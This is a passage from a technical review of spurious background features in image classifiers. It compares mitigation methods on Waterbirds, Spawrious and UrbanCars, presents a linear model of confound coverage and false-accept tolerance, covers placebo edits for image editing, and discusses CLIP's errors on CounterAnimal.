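| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |

GroupDRO lost 55 points and DFR lost 76, leaving both below ordinary training. Both methods give more influence to the groups in which the background is misleading. Without those groups, only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water remain, so balancing the groups only balances the two labels. DFR averaged 60.1% on the test images, not far above the 50% that a classifier using only the background would average.

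It is less clear why GroupDRO and DFR did worse than ERM. GroupDRO's shortfall is only about two standard errors, but DFR's is much larger. DFR refit the last layer on images in which bird and background always agree, which may have increased the weight on the background. The researchers also tuned every method with the minority groups present and kept the same settings after removing them, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

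Better settings could not have supplied the missing information. Alavi gives a short proof of this for data with a single confound. If a classifier's answer for a picture of a waterbird on land is right when the task is to name the bird, it is wrong when the task is to name the scenery, and vice versa. Its accuracies on mismatched pictures under the two tasks therefore add up to 100%. When the training images fit both tasks equally well, they provide no evidence that the task is to name the bird. ERM still reached 33.4%, presumably because the pretrained network could already recognise some of the birds.

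### Two ways to use a mask

A mask resolves this ambiguity by marking which pixels count. Chang and colleagues use it to make two kinds of extra training image. A factual image keeps the object and replaces the background, for example with noise, and its label stays the same. A counterfactual image keeps the background and fills in the place where the object was, and training then lowers the probability of the original label. If x is the original image, x_f the factual image and x_c the counterfactual one, the loss for an image with label y is

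ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x_f, y) − log(1 − P(y | x_c))

In the paper's own Waterbirds experiment, ordinary training classified 76.1% of the test images with mismatched backgrounds correctly. Training with noise backgrounds raised this to 80.7%, training with scenes where the bird was painted out raised it to 85.6%, and using both raised it to 89.6%. The method of painting out the bird mattered, because filling its area with noise or shuffled pixels gave lower accuracy than ordinary training.

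The counterfactual images also lowered accuracy on matching backgrounds from 98.4% to 95.2%, probably because Waterbirds has only two labels. If an empty lake is "not a waterbird", the only other label is "landbird", so the loss trains the network to associate water with landbirds. This partly reverses the shortcut instead of removing it. With nine classes, as in ImageNet-9, the probability taken from one label could spread over the other eight.

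AutoBackSwap has no loss for empty scenes. It trains a detector on the 287 hand-marked images to label each square of a 16 × 16 grid as bird or background. The detector's output gives two masks. A strict one cuts out the bird with as little scenery as possible, and a generous one removes every trace of the bird from the scene. A second network fills the hole. During training, the method rotates, resizes or shifts a cut-out bird and pastes it onto a filled-in scene from another training image.

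To choose that scene, AutoBackSwap picks one of the two labels at random and then takes a scene from an image with that label. The label stands in for the type of background, so the method doesn't need group labels. Picking any scene from the training set worked almost as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% when the minority groups were missing. Either way, many waterbirds end up on land, and AutoBackSwap scores well without the minority groups because it recreates them like this.

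The result depends more on the masks than on the filling. Simple fillings, such as the scene's average colour, lowered accuracy by only about two points. But worst-group accuracy fell sharply when the hand-marked examples counted a square as bird only if the bird covered it completely, probably because pieces of wing and tail stayed behind in the scenes. Marking every square that the bird touched did little harm.

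The researchers repeated the comparison with a vision transformer, without retuning the settings. When they removed the minority groups, Chang and colleagues' method fell from 78.5% to 45.5%, while AutoBackSwap fell only from 90.8% to 89.8%. Masks alone therefore do not guarantee that a method will maintain its performance without these groups.

### When groups of classes exchange backgrounds

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) avoids the class imbalance of Waterbirds by using equal numbers of images of four dog breeds. An image generator produced pictures of the dogs against six kinds of background, and a captioning program helped discard those without a visible dog.

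In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, but between 3% and 13% of its training images show a background that all the breeds share. The many-to-many version has no such exceptions. In one split, all the training images of bulldogs and dachshunds show beaches or snow, and all those of labradors and corgis show deserts or mountains. In the test images, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

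A network could use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds, then use the dog to choose between them. It would get every training image right and every test image wrong. This strategy requires telling a bulldog from a dachshund, so learning something about dogs doesn't stop the network from relying on the background.

The AutoBackSwap paper reports these worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

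| Method | One-to-one, easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| GroupDRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

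GroupDRO beats ERM on all three one-to-one splits, where the training data includes a few exceptions, but GroupDRO and DFR both lose to ERM on the three many-to-many splits. This matches the Waterbirds result, though a shortage of one label can't be the cause here. The two mask-based methods score within about three points of each other on the many-to-many splits, so AutoBackSwap's large lead on Waterbirds doesn't recur.

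The difficulty levels mean little outside this table. Lynch and colleagues assigned them according to how well ERM did, and their paper and code label the many-to-many splits differently. The AutoBackSwap experiments use the labels from the code. In the original study, the best of six methods averaged 68.9% on the many-to-many split that the paper calls hard.

### UrbanCars and its three gaps

Removing exceptions makes a known confound harder to correct. When there are two confounds, a method may reduce reliance on one while increasing reliance on the other. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces UrbanCars to study this. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background scene and another object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban cars usually appear in an alley or at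 a crosswalk, beside an object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars usually appear on a forest or field road, beside a cow or a horse.

The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, and the two are independent within each type of car. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With 4,000 training images of each type of car, about 10 have both the wrong background and the wrong object. The test set has equal numbers of every combination.

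Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images in which both confounds mislead, so Li and colleagues add three gaps, each measured against in-distribution accuracy, which weights the test groups by their frequency in training. The background gap is the accuracy on images where only the background misleads, minus in-distribution accuracy. The object gap is the same difference for images where only the object misleads, and the combined gap is for images where both mislead. A gap near zero is best.

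| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both kinds of label | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
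| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With labels for the background only, GroupDRO shrinks the background gap but more than doubles the object gap. With labels for the object only, the opposite happens. Both results would look like successes if only the labelled confound were measured. The combined gap shrinks in both cases, so the method helps on the hardest images but harms others.

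Just Train Twice has the same problem, though it uses no labels for either confound in training. It relies on a first model's mistakes to find the minority groups, so the result depends on when that model stops training. After one epoch (a pass through the data), the ERM model's answers matched the background's type 82.6% of the time and the object's type 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. The first model's mistakes therefore mainly reflect the background if training stops after one epoch, and reflect the object more if it stops after two.

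Last Layer Ensemble is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains several final layers, each on images with a different kind of edit, and combines their outputs according to which edit an image seems to have. It has the smallest combined gap in the table, but its edits swap the same backgrounds and objects that serve as confounds in the benchmark.

DFR's results also depend heavily on having exceptions. With both kinds of label, Li and colleagues found a combined gap of −45.2, whereas Alavi found −3.6 on a rebuilt copy of UrbanCars. Alavi refitted the last layer on the balanced validation set, which has 125 images in every group. If Li and colleagues refitted it on training images, they had only about 10 in each of the smallest groups, which would explain much of the difference.

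### An additive rule for the margin

ERM's combined gap of 69.2 points is far larger than the sum of its two separate gaps, 26.5 points. A model that adds up the evidence from each cue can produce this pattern. Most of its answers stay right if the car and one helpful confound together outweigh one misleading confound, but two misleading confounds can outweigh the car.

Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* turns this idea into a linear model. Each input has a core feature, such as the car, and several confounds. Each feature either supports the correct label or opposes it. In one version of the model, a feature that agrees with the label in a share q of the training images has the strength

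s = log(q / (1 − q))

A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94. The strengths add because, in the model, the features are independent given the label. Logistic regression with unlimited data finds exactly these weights. If edits set a confound at random, it agrees with the label half the time, and its strength becomes log 1 = 0. Alavi calls such a confound covered, and coverage is the share of a dataset's confounds that the edits randomise.

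The margin for a group of images is

M = s_core + Σ (strengths of uncovered confounds that agree with the label) − Σ (strengths of uncovered confounds that mislead)

The classifier is right when M is above zero. A second version of the model, for training data without exceptions, uses the same rule but sets each feature's strength to the square of its size in the input. A larger confound therefore counts for more even if it is no more reliable, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

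Suppose the core has a strength of 2, the background 1.5 and the object 3. In the first version, these features would agree with the label about 88%, 82% and 95% of the time. The margins are:

| Images | Nothing covered | Background covered | Object covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confound misleads | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
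| Only the object misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

When only the object misleads, the classifier has a margin of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 and answers correctly. Covering the background removes the helpful 1.5, so the margin drops to −1 and the classifier answers incorrectly. The worst margin rises from −2.5 to −1, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero, and two groups now fail instead of one.

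In general, covering a confound of strength s causes a correctly classified group to be misclassified when the confound had been helping that group and the group's margin was above zero but no more than s. The worst margin can only rise, because covering a confound removes one of the terms that lower it. Under this model, worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage increases, even though some groups get worse.

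The table also shows that a method doesn't need to cover every confound. Covering the object alone makes every margin positive, because the core's strength of 2 exceeds the background's 1.5. A method covers the fewest confounds by starting with the strongest and stopping once the core outweighs the remaining ones combined.

GroupDRO reweights images rather than randomising confounds, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to the UrbanCars results above. But if labels for one confound reduce the model's reliance on it, images that the model had classified correctly only because of that confound would fail in the same way.

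Alavi tested the rule on deep networks with pictures of cats and dogs that contained four artificial confounds. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. When Alavi covered one more confound at a time, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy went in the predicted direction. One prediction that failed was that groups whose misleading confounds were all covered would not lose accuracy from further coverage. They lost 8.5 points, which Alavi attributes to hard-to-recognise animals that the network had classified correctly only with help from another confound.

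In a larger version with eight confounds, training the network to ignore four of them lowered its accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the others were misleading. The training did not carry over to the other confounds.

### A watermark on Waterbirds

Watermarks can be confounds in real datasets. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

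Waterbirds-2S is Alavi's version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. A pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training had 98.9% accuracy on Waterbirds-2S images distributed like the training set and 66.5% on the worst group. The estimated strength was 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark.

Alavi then retrained the network with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose, to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both.

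The directions of the changes match the rule, and covering the stronger confound helped the worst group more. The changes are gradual because some birds within a group are easier to recognise than others. These results are good evidence for the mechanism on composites with two known confounds and exact edits. Ordinary photographs may contain confounds that no one has listed, in which case we can't know how much of the total strength remains uncovered.

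### Methods that share the test's edits

Alavi also developed a training method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It tries candidate image edits on a trained network, keeps those that change the network's scores more than irrelevant edits do, and retrains the network on edited images without using group labels. On Waterbirds, the edit uses the original CUB mask to paste the bird onto a new photograph from one of the benchmark's four scene categories, with water or land chosen at random.

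Sagawa and colleagues built the balanced test set in almost the same way. The proportion of waterbirds is also similar, at 23% in training and 22% in the test set. Retraining on these edits is therefore close to training on the test distribution with different birds. PEEL's worst-group accuracy of 94.0% is a useful estimate of how well a network can do when the background carries no information, but it is weak evidence that the method would work for someone who didn't know how the benchmark was built.

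Other methods share parts of that recipe. DFR often refits its last layer on balanced validation images, which come from the same process as the test images. AutoBackSwap doesn't use the CUB masks, but it pastes birds onto scenes from the same four categories. Chang and colleagues' method uses the CUB masks with artificial fillings. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Exact edits are appropriate for testing whether randomising a known confound has the predicted effect, because faulty edits would obscure the answer, but they are too favourable for judging how well a method would work on a new dataset.

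Chang and colleagues left one of their own variants out of a comparison because it replaces each background with one from an image of another class, much as the Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next test sets of ImageNet-9 do. They considered this similarity an "unfair advantage". When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, for example, its accuracy rose on that test set but fell on the original photographs.

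In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) use their method, SPIRE, to add or remove objects in training photographs, such as the people who usually appear with tennis rackets. They follow a stricter rule for testing, measuring accuracy on unedited photographs with and without each object, so a network can't gain by recognising traces of the editing. They made an exception for skin lesions, where they edited test images because they had too few malignant examples with the confound, a coloured sticker. They warn that these edited images may have influenced some of the skin lesion results.

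Citybirds would allow a similar check while keeping control over the images. Researchers could train a network with edits that use only forests and lakes, then test it on the same test birds in front of streets and farms. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the network had learned to ignore only the scenery in the edits, rather than backgrounds in general.

Alavi's own results show how much the exact edits contribute. A variant of PEEL infers the confounds from the network's mistakes, then applies either the benchmark's exact edits or edits from an image generator. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The Spawrious columns cover the hard splits, which have no exact edits.

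| Method | Waterbirds-2S | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| PEEL variant, exact edits | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – |
| PEEL variant, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

With exact edits, the variant beats both group-label methods on all three datasets where such edits exist, though it leads DFR on Waterbirds by only 1.3 points. Using generated edits instead lowers its scores by 13 to 22 points, putting it behind both methods. It still improves on ERM throughout the table, and it scores highest on many-to-many Spawrious, where the training data contain no exceptions for GroupDRO and DFR to use.

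According to the true masks, the generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases. The larger problem was that they often left the confound in place, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. In terms of the linear model, the method had found the right confound but only partly covered it.

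## Editing artefacts, placebo edits and faulty edits

The generated edits in Alavi's final experiments rarely damaged the object because the editor could not change it. In a pilot, Alavi tried InstructPix2Pix, a program that redraws a whole picture from a written instruction. It altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits on three datasets. A second model then checked the edits, but 64% of the Waterbirds edits it accepted had an altered bird. Pasting the original object back over the new picture reduced this to zero. Without that step, a classifier that changes its answer after an edit may be responding to the altered bird rather than the new background.

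### What else an edit can change

Cutting out a bird and pasting it onto a new background doesn't change the bird, but it can change more than the type of background. The table shows how each fault is likely to affect an estimate of how much a trained classifier relies on the background.

| Fault | Likely bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rough or visible edges | Reliance looks too high, because the edges themselves cause errors | Paste the object onto another background of the same type |
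| A rim of the old background | Reliance looks too low, because the old scene still helps | Trim the mask by a few pixels and test again |
| A silhouette in a blanked-out region | The background alone looks too informative, because the outline reveals the object | Use a hole of the same area with an unrelated shape |
| Mismatched light or scale | Reliance usually looks too high, because the object is harder to recognise | Compare pairs with similar brightness and object size |
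| Traces of an object removed from the new scene | Reliance looks too high, because a leftover wing or tail misleads the classifier | Test the filled-in scenes before pasting anything onto them |
| An altered object | Reliance looks too high, because the changed answer may be right | Compare the object's pixels before and after, and inspect a sample |
| A background that didn't change type | Reliance looks too low, because the classifier had nothing to respond to | Check the result with a separate background classifier |

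The last fault is easy to miss. For one of Alavi's editors, the checking model classified 92.5% of the Waterbirds edits as successful, but a separate background classifier detected the intended background type in only 53% of those.

The outline of a blanked-out object can help a network classify the image. When Xiao and colleagues blacked out the object's exact shape, their IN-9L network still classified 55.8% of the images correctly, compared with 34.0% when they blacked out a rectangle around the object. Their text gives the difference as about 13 points, but their results table gives 22. The rectangle also hides more of the background, so the outline can't account for the whole difference. Even a rectangle reveals the object's approximate size. A network trained only on objects against black was right on about 23% of images with the object removed, compared with 11% for guessing.

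*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) separates three effects of blanking out a region: the loss of its content, the fill colour and the shape of the hole. To isolate the effect of shape, it compares object-shaped holes with broken-up ones. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines, filling the hole with black or grey lowered accuracy much less than the paper's own masking method, which depends less on the outline.

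Masks can carry a lot of information about the label. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), a classifier given only masks of the pixels that an explanation method scored as important reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The paper recommends filling in the removed pixels so that the mask is hard to infer from the finished image.

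A network that learns to make masks can use them to encode the class label. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019), a network chose which parts of a picture to show to a classifier. Each picture had one of five handwritten digits and four plain rectangles. The network often showed the rectangles and hid the digit, yet the classifier was right about 99% of the time, because the choice of rectangles indicated the digit. Uncovering random extra patches disrupted this code, and accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Uncovering random patches during training as well kept accuracy above 93% for every digit. Masks from a network that had access to the class labels are therefore risky to use when building a clone.

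Artefacts matter in training too. Every picture in Waterbirds and Citybirds is a composite, so a visible edge doesn't distinguish one group from another. But if someone edited only the minority groups, any side effect of editing would identify those groups. Alavi's Waterbirds edits, for example, squashed the new scenes into squares, while the original composites kept their scenes in proportion. Alavi edited every training image, which avoids this problem.

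### Subtracting the effect of a placebo

For a bird on a lake, the best placebo edit is another lake, pasted in the same way. Let s be the classifier's score for the bird's label minus its score for the other label. The effect of the background's type is then

(average change in s after a swap to the opposite type) − (average change in s after a swap to the same type)

Both swaps cut out the bird, leave an edge and introduce an unfamiliar scene. If these side effects are the same on average for both swaps and add to the effect of the background's type, subtracting one swap's effect from the other's removes them. ImageNet-9 makes the same comparison by subtracting accuracies on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

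In one of Alavi's Waterbirds runs, swapping the background to the opposite type lowered s by an average of 8.65 for images the network had classified very confidently. Swapping to another background of the same type, the placebo edit, lowered it by 1.87. The difference, 6.78, is a better estimate of the effect of land versus water than the raw 8.65, more than a fifth of which came from the placebo.

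Score changes must keep their signs when the placebo's effect is subtracted. If a placebo raises half the scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, its average effect is zero but its average absolute change is 1, so subtracting absolute changes would remove too much.

Some side effects may remain after the subtraction. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* acknowledges that its composites ignore whether an object fits its new scene. A gull photographed in bright sunlight may suit another lake better than a dark forest. Moving it to the forest then changes how well the lighting matches as well as the type of background, and the lake placebo doesn't correct for the change in lighting match.

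#### Why a flip or a blur is not enough

Flipping a picture or slightly changing its colours is also harmless, and it shows whether a classifier is unstable in general. But neither edit cuts anything out or introduces a new scene. Alavi first compared background swaps with a small brightness change and a slight blur, but this comparison proved too weak.

The problem arose because Alavi tested confounds on the images the network was most and least confident about, and almost any large edit moves extreme scores towards the middle, an effect known as regression to the mean. On the least confident Waterbirds images, a same-type swap raised s by about 1.1 whereas the blur lowered it by about 1.9, so the blur could not be used to estimate the side effects of a swap.

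When the test compared edits only with brightness and blur changes, it wrongly confirmed 14 of 64 placebo swaps as evidence of a confound. It also confirmed 9 of 28 confounds that the network had already been retrained to ignore. When Alavi also required each edit to beat a placebo made by the same operation, both numbers fell to zero, and all 34 genuine first-round tests still passed. Alavi added this requirement after seeing the results, so it checks the original test but does not confirm a prediction made in advance.

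Some edits have no placebo. For example, there is no placebo for adding a watermark, because a picture can lack a watermark in only one way. Alavi therefore tested removal instead, comparing pictures whose watermark had been removed with pictures whose watermark had been moved.

A generated placebo can also change the background's type, which it should leave alone. When Alavi's image generator redrew a background from a description of its current content, the type changed in up to 23% of the accepted edits. Suppose the real edit changes the type in 40% of pictures and the placebo does so in 20%. If each change of type lowers s by 4, the average drops are 1.6 and 0.8, and subtracting one from the other gives 0.8. Dividing this by 0.2, the difference between the two rates of type change, recovers the 4, as long as the changes of type are similar in both sets.

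### The random teacher

Training on edited images can improve a classifier just by giving it more data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) includes a control for this. Its method alters a picture until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the feature that defines the label has changed. If only the confound has changed, the method adds the picture to the training set with its original label. The teacher may be a person, a network trained on data without the confound, or a program that checks where the picture changed.

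The control is a "random teacher" that keeps or discards each altered picture at random. The researchers compared the teachers on artificial pictures of a square whose brightness correlated with the background's. After one round, all three informed teachers had improved the classifier, while the random teacher had reduced its accuracy to chance.

This shows that the teacher's judgement matters, but the random teacher is not a neutral placebo. It lets in pictures whose defining feature has changed while their label has not, so it adds wrong labels as well as extra data. These wrong labels make the control perform worse, so any useful method looks better by comparison.

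DiffAug, another of Bender and colleagues' baselines, comes closer to measuring the benefit of extra data. It uses the same image generator but varies the pictures without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the groups, with 1,000 training images and a strong confound in the first four datasets.

| Dataset | Original classifier | DiffAug | Method with teacher |
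|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces with a copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Tissue samples from different hospitals | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

On the smiling faces, DiffAug produced about 12 of the method's 28 points of improvement. On the last three datasets it changed nothing, so extra pictures alone probably don't explain the gains there.

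### How many false accepts a model can tolerate

A false accept is an edit that passes as label-preserving although it changed the object. In the linear model of coverage, this means that the bird becomes the other type but keeps its old label. If the bird originally agrees with the label with probability p, and a share δ of the training images are false accepts, the agreement falls to

p′ = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

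Let R be the sum of the log-odds of the uncovered confounds, the ones that the edits don't randomise. When all of them mislead, the classifier is right only if the log-odds of p′ exceed R. The function σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ) turns log-odds back into a probability, so the condition is p′ > σ(R). Solving for δ gives Alavi's tolerance:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.95 and one confound that the edits don't cover agrees with the label 90% of the time, σ(R) is 0.90 and the tolerance is 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. If the edits cover every confound, R is 0, σ(R) is 0.5 and the tolerance rises to 50%. Several weak confounds can lower the tolerance as much as one strong one. For example, two that agree with the label 80% and 70% of the time lower it to about 5.2%.

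The formula assumes that both labels are equally common. When one label is rarer, the model favours the other, and R grows by |log(π/(1 − π))|, where π is the rarer label's share of the images. With 23% waterbirds, as in the Waterbirds dataset, the 5.6% tolerance falls to zero, and the model would misclassify waterbirds with the misleading confound even if every edit were perfect.

Alavi discovered that this imbalance matters when a prediction failed. For Waterbirds-2S, the original formula gave a tolerance of 10% when the edits covered only the background and 50% when they also covered the watermark. Accounting for the shortage of waterbirds lowered these figures to 3% and 21%, which fit the results much better. When the edits covered only the background, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When they covered both, the network began to label everything a landbird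 at 20% false accepts.

Deep networks don't always have a sharp limit. In Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs, with all four confounds covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as false accepts rose to 30%. The formula is better for identifying fragile conditions than for setting a safe error rate.

#### When one false accept is enough

The tolerance can disappear if the training data have no exceptions and the model fits every image exactly. Suppose the edits randomise the background but leave a watermark that appears on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture. Suppose also that a faulty edit turns one gull into a sparrow but keeps the watermark and the label "waterbird".

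To fit this picture, a model that ignores backgrounds must label a sparrow with a watermark as a waterbird. In the test set, sparrows with watermarks belong to the group where the watermark is misleading, and their correct label is "landbird". In the linear model, all pictures in this group look the same apart from their backgrounds, so a model that ignores backgrounds and fits the one faulty edit gets all of them wrong.

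In a simulation with one false accept among 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large parameters prevented this. In theory, one genuine exception in the training data, such as a real sparrow with a watermark, would also keep the model from completely ignoring the bird.

A deep network can memorise a faulty image by its individual details, so a single mistake is unlikely to do this much damage. But fitting the data closely still made the problem worse on Waterbirds-2S. With 5% false accepts and only the background covered, worst-group accuracy was 47.2% for networks trained to fit every image and 63.4% for networks with standard training.

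### An error bound based on an audit

Auditing a random sample of accepted edits gives an upper limit on the false-accept rate. If all 50 edits in a sample are sound, the rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is within the example's 5.6% tolerance would take 53 edits, all sound. Alavi's method keeps a type of edit if the upper limit is at most 15%, so a type can pass with three bad edits out of 50.

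Alavi uses the audit to limit a classifier's error on edited pictures:

error on edited pictures ≤ error on ordinary pictures + (share of accepted edits that change its answer) / (1 − upper limit on false accepts) + sampling margins

If an edit preserves the label, the classifier can be wrong afterwards only if it was already wrong or the edit changed its answer. Dividing the rate of changed answers by one minus the false-accept rate allows for changes that faulty edits may have hidden. For example, if the ordinary error is 3%, the answer changes in 4% of edits and the false-accept rate is at most 10%, the limit is 3 + 4/0.9, or 7.4%, plus the sampling margins. With several types of edit, the one with the largest quotient sets the limit.

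On Waterbirds-2S, the limits were between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured errors were between 1.6% and 1.8%. Sampling margins account for about 6 points of each limit, so more test images would tighten the limits considerably.

The bound requires test images that were not used to train the classifier or choose the edits, and an audit that makes no mistakes. Alavi's audits were all automatic, so they may have made mistakes outside the simulations. The accepted, valid edits must also be representative of all the images. When Alavi simulated a checker that rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the classifier's answer, the bound failed in 98% of the runs. It did not fail when the checker rejected half of these edits.

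Real checkers could have this bias because they may rely on the same confounds. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% on Waterbirds. It might reject a sound edit that puts a gull in a forest, the kind of picture the test needs, because it no longer recognises the gull. In two other experiments, CLIP accepted 79% and 92% of the edits that had altered the object.

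The bound doesn't cover confounds that nobody edited, or several edits applied together. In one simulation, adding the separate effects of two edits gave a predicted error of 52%, but applying both produced an error of 100%. The bound also applies only to the average error over all pictures, so a small group could have a much higher error.

### Checking a new clone

Suppose a team builds a clone of Waterbirds in which snow replaces water and desert replaces land. They could check it as follows, deciding what counts as a failure before they train any mitigation method:

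1. Compare the clone with the original bird by bird. Each bird should have the same position, the same place in the training, validation or test set, and the corresponding type of background. The sizes of the four training groups should also match. Inside a slightly trimmed mask, the pixels should match.

2. Inspect 100 random composites and all 56 training images of waterbirds in the desert. The random sample will contain only about one of those 56 images. If none of the 100 has a visible fault, the overall fault rate is probably below 3%.

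3. Test the scenes without the pasted birds. A simple classifier should separate snow from desert about as well as it separates water from land. The team should also remove any scene that already contains a bird.

4. Look for traces of the old photographs. Assign the new backgrounds at random, grey out everything except a narrow band just outside each bird, and train a classifier to predict the type of bird. Then repeat this with the band in one flat colour, which leaves only the outline. If accuracy is higher with the real band, part of the old background has probably survived.

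5. Run the placebo test on an ordinary classifier trained on the clone. Suppose accuracy falls by 25 points when birds move to the opposite type of scene and by 2 points when they move to another scene of the same type. The type of scene then accounts for about 23 points. If the drops are 3 and 2 points, the confound is too weak for the clone to be a useful test of mitigation methods.

6. Damage the masks on purpose. *Inference Dynamics* uses masks that are too small, too large, shifted, missing pieces or extended into the wrong areas to test its own correction method. The team could rebuild the test set with small errors of each kind. If moving the mask by a few pixels changes which method does best, the clone is partly measuring the quality of the cut-outs.

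7. Build a placebo clone with the same code and the same bird assignments, but with new photographs of forests and lakes. Suppose a method scores 87% on Waterbirds, 85% on the placebo clone and 78% on the snow-and-desert clone. Rebuilding the dataset then accounts for about 2 points of the 9-point drop, and the new types of scenery for about 7. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether differences of this size are larger than chance.

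## From composites to natural photographs

A clone that passes all these checks still consists of birds pasted onto scenes, so a method could do well on it and fail on real pictures. Natural photographs avoid this problem, but other things can change along with the background. A polar bear on dirt may also be further from the camera than one on snow, or partly hidden, and either difference could make the bear harder to recognise.

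### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They used it to study CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. CLIP can classify pictures without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing a picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and picking the closest match.

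The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, and cover 45 kinds of animal. An easy set shows each animal against a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and a hard set shows it against a less common one, such as dirt. CLIP models consistently did better on the easy set, and Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that the models rely on backgrounds.

However, the division of backgrounds into easy and hard also depends on CLIP's accuracy, which can exaggerate the gap between them. Suppose an animal appears against six kinds of background, with 100 photographs of each, and CLIP's true accuracy is 70% on all six. By chance alone, its best and worst measured accuracies would typically differ by about 12 points. Averaging over 45 animals wouldn't remove this error, because the selection tends to inflate the gap for every animal. Choosing the backgrounds with half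 the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

### Tracing errors to the background

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue that most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal have causes other than the background. The version of CLIP they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, and they traced only 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background.

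These two figures appear to be shares of the errors, not of all the photographs, because confusions between similar-looking classes make up 60.4% in the same breakdown, and CLIP got a smaller share of the photographs wrong than that. If so, background errors affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, and would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the sets.

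To trace an error, the method starts with the small square patches into which CLIP divides a picture. It sorts patches with similar internal features into clusters, so the water might form one cluster and the bird another. It then stops the network from using one cluster at a time and measures how much worse the picture matches the predicted label. If s is the original similarity between picture and label, and s_k is the similarity without cluster k, the cluster's weight is

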